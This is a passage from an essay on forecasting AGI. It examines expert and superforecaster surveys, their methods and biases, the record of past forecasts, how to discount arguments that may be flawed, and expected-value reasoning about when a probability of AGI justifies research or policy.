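Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI. The panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most of the panel does agree before 2100,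 the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the 80 per cent chance of that by the 50 per cent chance that AGI then arrives by 2050 gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this kind.

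AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents, taken together, gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date given the same chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

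When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart had found an even wider gap in the 2023 survey, between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Citing only 2042 therefore gives an incomplete account of the researchers' opinion.

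Even the answers to a single survey question can yield different dates, depending on how analysts combine them. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by a certain year at 5, 30 and 90 per cent, the median is 30 per cent but the average is about 42 per cent.

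Company leaders tend to give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent.

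### Doubting the method while expecting the result

The question behind the 76 per cent was about a method, though people sometimes cite the figure as if most researchers thought AGI was a fantasy. Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents expect a different method to be needed. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, like the explicit rules and logic of early AI. The AAAI report's chapter on AI with a body says there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines of this kind that match people.

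Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. In the survey, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9 per cent thought it could not be achieved, so at least 48 per cent thought a breakthrough necessary without ruling AGI out. Two-thirds said that AGI already exists or will exist within five years. At least 18 per cent of the sample must therefore have held this view while also thinking a breakthrough necessary, which means they expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. A sample this small gives only a rough idea of the proportions in the whole field, but it does show that some researchers hold both views.

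For example, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the AAAI panel, has called the huge investment in scaling misplaced. He has also argued for years that people should prepare for machines more capable than themselves.

### How well forecasters have done

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was badly wrong. His forecast that a computer would become world chess champion came true, but thirty years late.

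In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come. Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that people develop good judgment where they get quick and frequent feedback, and people who predict AGI get hardly any.

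The date in the latest AI Impacts survey was 18 years away when the researchers answered, well inside that suspicious range. However, the dates in the earlier surveys were 45, 37 and 24 years away. A habit of saying "about twenty years" would not explain why the distance shrank, but real progress or a general rise in excitement about AI might.

Recent mistakes have often been underestimates of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks four times out of five. The best model could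 already complete 1.5-hour tasks at that rate when the survey opened, and 3.1-hour tasks before it closed.

The Riemann hypothesis is a more dramatic case. Levent Alpöge produced a proof of it with Claude's help in November 2026. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. If that chance were spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2026, only about 4 per cent would fall in 2026.

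Forecasters who underestimate progress on particular tests may still be right about when AGI will come, because the remaining tasks may be much harder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. Their short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term view. Forecasters have erred in both directions, as Simon's prediction and the olympiad show, so the record supports a wide range of dates and offers no simple correction that would make a survey's answer reliable.

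### Who answers, and who gains

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to its survey, and about one person in ten replied. If researchers who take AGI seriously are more likely to respond, the results will exaggerate the field's confidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. For example, if 80 per cent of respondents expected AGI by some date but only half of non-respondents did, the true share would be 53 per cent.

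Estimates of AI risk, a related subject, show how much a self-selected group can differ from other respondents. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard gave a median chance of about 50 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The two groups also differed in other ways, and the audience answered more than two years later. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the AI Impacts method and thinks misunderstandings have made it look weaker than it is.

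The AI Impacts sample may also lean the other way, because it probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at those companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also profit when others believe in AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may be made with "at least one eye on marketing". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with AI company staff in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Academics are not neutral either,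 since many work on methods that scaling has pushed aside.

If a chief executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, the announcement is almost no evidence that it is. A survey of researchers with less at stake deserves more weight, though not as much as its size suggests, because researchers have read the same papers and seen the same test results as everyone else who follows the field. A reader who has already adjusted a probability for those results should not adjust it by the full amount again after learning that the results impressed many researchers.

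The experts also disagree widely. On the question about Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81 per cent or more and another quarter at about 30 per cent or less. Still, few of them say "never". An outsider who is nearly certain that AGI cannot be built needs to explain what most specialists have missed, most naturally by arguing that AGI is impossible.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

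Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described a trap for anyone who relies on such an argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute. But an argument gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound, and sometimes it isn't. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

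P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose someone argues that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, then the possibility of a mistake alone adds one in a million to the overall chance of disaster, which is a thousand times the original estimate.

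Careful experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists calculated that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes, because one form of lithium in the bomb took part in the reaction when they had assumed it would not.

A reader might be 70 per cent confident in an argument that AGI can never be built, such as Landgrebe and Smith's. If the argument is sound, the chance of AGI is zero. If it fails, the reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of AGI this century. This reader believes that AGI is probably impossible, but must still give it a 12 per cent chance of being built this century (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12).

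| Confidence in the impossibility argument | Resulting chance of AGI this century |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97.5% | 1% |
| 99.75% | 0.1% |

To lower the chance to 1 in 1,000, the reader would need the sort of confidence people have in a well-checked theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem, but it is doubtful whether it applies to human behaviour, and checking the mathematics won't settle that.

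A sceptic could combine several arguments against AGI. If three were independent and each deserved 70 per cent confidence, the chance that all three fail would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance of AGI would be about 1 per cent. But few of the well-known objections to AI are arguments that nobody can build a machine that does what people do. Searle's is not, for example. The few that are can hardly be called independent. Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and colleagues, deny that training on data can reproduce human abilities, so a single machine that learned those abilities from data would refute both arguments.

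The sceptic can also dispute the 40 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI very unlikely even without the argument might put it at 5 per cent, which lowers the total to 1.5 per cent. The formula doesn't determine which of these figures to use, and it doesn't make every strange idea probable. The laws that rule out perpetual motion have survived far more tests than any argument about AGI, and even if one of them turned out to be slightly wrong, a working perpetual motion machine would still be very unlikely.

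Believers in AGI should also allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. The remaining 25 per cent partly accounts for the possibility that the author is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### What probability deserves attention

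People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would cost them far more than the insurance. The standard way to make this exact is *expected value*, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability of AGI, *L* the loss it would cause if nobody prepared, and *q* the share of that loss that a certain measure would prevent. The measure is worth its cost *C* if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

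*p* > *C*/(*qL*).

How probable AGI must be to justify a measure depends on the measure's cost and benefit, so no single probability justifies everything people might do about AGI. A measure that prevents 1 per cent of a £1 trillion loss saves £10 billion if AGI arrives. It is worth paying for at any probability above 1 per cent if it costs £100 million, but only above 50 per cent if it costs £5 billion. Someone who puts the probability at 12 per cent should therefore support the measure at the lower cost and reject it at the higher one.

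In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses a story to argue that AGI deserves attention. A superior alien civilization writes that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. The story is a good response to people who say AGI is too far off to think about, but a poor one to people who think it too unlikely, because in the story the aliens are definitely coming.

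Nick Bostrom intends his version of the argument to hold even when the probabilities are very small. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimates that at least 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

Bostrom also wrote about the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which contains £10, and promises to use magic to repay you tomorrow. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. He then offers £100 trillion, which makes the expected value of handing over the wallet £100. You should obviously keep the wallet. If you let tiny probabilities of enormous rewards guide you, anyone can exploit you by naming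 a larger reward.

The objection is serious for Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, but it does not apply to a 12 per cent chance of AGI, which is close to the chance of rolling a nine with two dice. People routinely plan for events of that probability. The objection may still apply to a particular project that has only a minute chance of making a difference, however likely AGI is.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to support a forecast of human extinction from AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for this risk. The third is personal judgment, and nobody can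 check whether a forecaster's judgment is good for events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government which restricts what people do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's personal estimate doesn't provide such reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability of extinction, but much of their argument also applies to estimates of the probability of AGI. The 40 per cent in the calculation above is a personal judgment too. However, the probability isn't necessarily low just because the estimate is unreliable. If the 12 per cent could as easily be 3 or 30, a measure that is justified at 1 per cent is still worthwhile, but there is little support for one that needs at least 10 per cent. Their argument gives officials a good reason to prefer policies that would make sense anywhere in the range.

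A probability threshold applies only to the event it was set for. A panel of 272 experts estimated the chances of various AI catastrophes by 2030, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that many systems for managing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". A 12 per cent chance of AGI this century does not reach that threshold, because AGI need not be a catastrophe. If AGI had a one in ten chance of being catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe from AGI would be 1.2 per cent, spread over the rest of the century.

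Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the objection that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws research and regulation away from the discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights that AI already causes. Some critics also suspect companies of talking up the distant future to distract people from these harms. In the AAAI survey, 58 per cent of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety said AI ethics research had too few resources.

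People can worry about AI's future risks and its present harms at the same time. In the latest AI Impacts survey, where half the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, the most common worry was false information, which concerned 83 per cent of them. But budgets and parliamentary time are limited. A ministry with ten specialists cannot assign all ten to both problems, and one reason to favour present harm is that it is certain. Some work, such as independent testing of new models, helps with both problems and is a sensible place to start.

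### Studying a possibility and acting on it

In January 2025 astronomers calculated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4, probably between 40 and 90 metres across, had more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That passed the agreed threshold for a warning, so an international network issued one. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid's path, but nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft to deflect it. The estimated chance rose to about 3 per cent in February, then fell to almost nothing within days as astronomers made more observations.

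A probability of 1 per cent was enough to justify looking harder, because looking cost little and would show whether anything expensive was necessary. The same reasoning justifies studying AGI if its probability is 12 per cent, and probably even if it is 1 per cent. Researchers can build tests from material no model has been trained on, keep dated records of forecasts to check later, and try to find out which tasks models do not get better at with more training. This work is useful even to someone who expects it to show that AGI is impossible.

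A government that wanted to halt the development of AI, or to redesign its pension system for a world without jobs, would need more than a higher probability of AGI. It would also need evidence, which a forecast of AGI does not provide, that the policy would help if AGI came and would not do too much damage if it didn't. But waiting for certainty could leave too little time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a particular ability can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. A government could deal with this by deciding in advance what it will do if a model passes a certain test, much as the astronomers had agreed on their 1 per cent threshold.

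A company that builds data centres because it expects AGI is also acting on the possibility, and should meet the same standard. If the probability is 12 per cent, the investment makes sense only if the return from AGI would be enormous or the computers will recover their cost through other uses.
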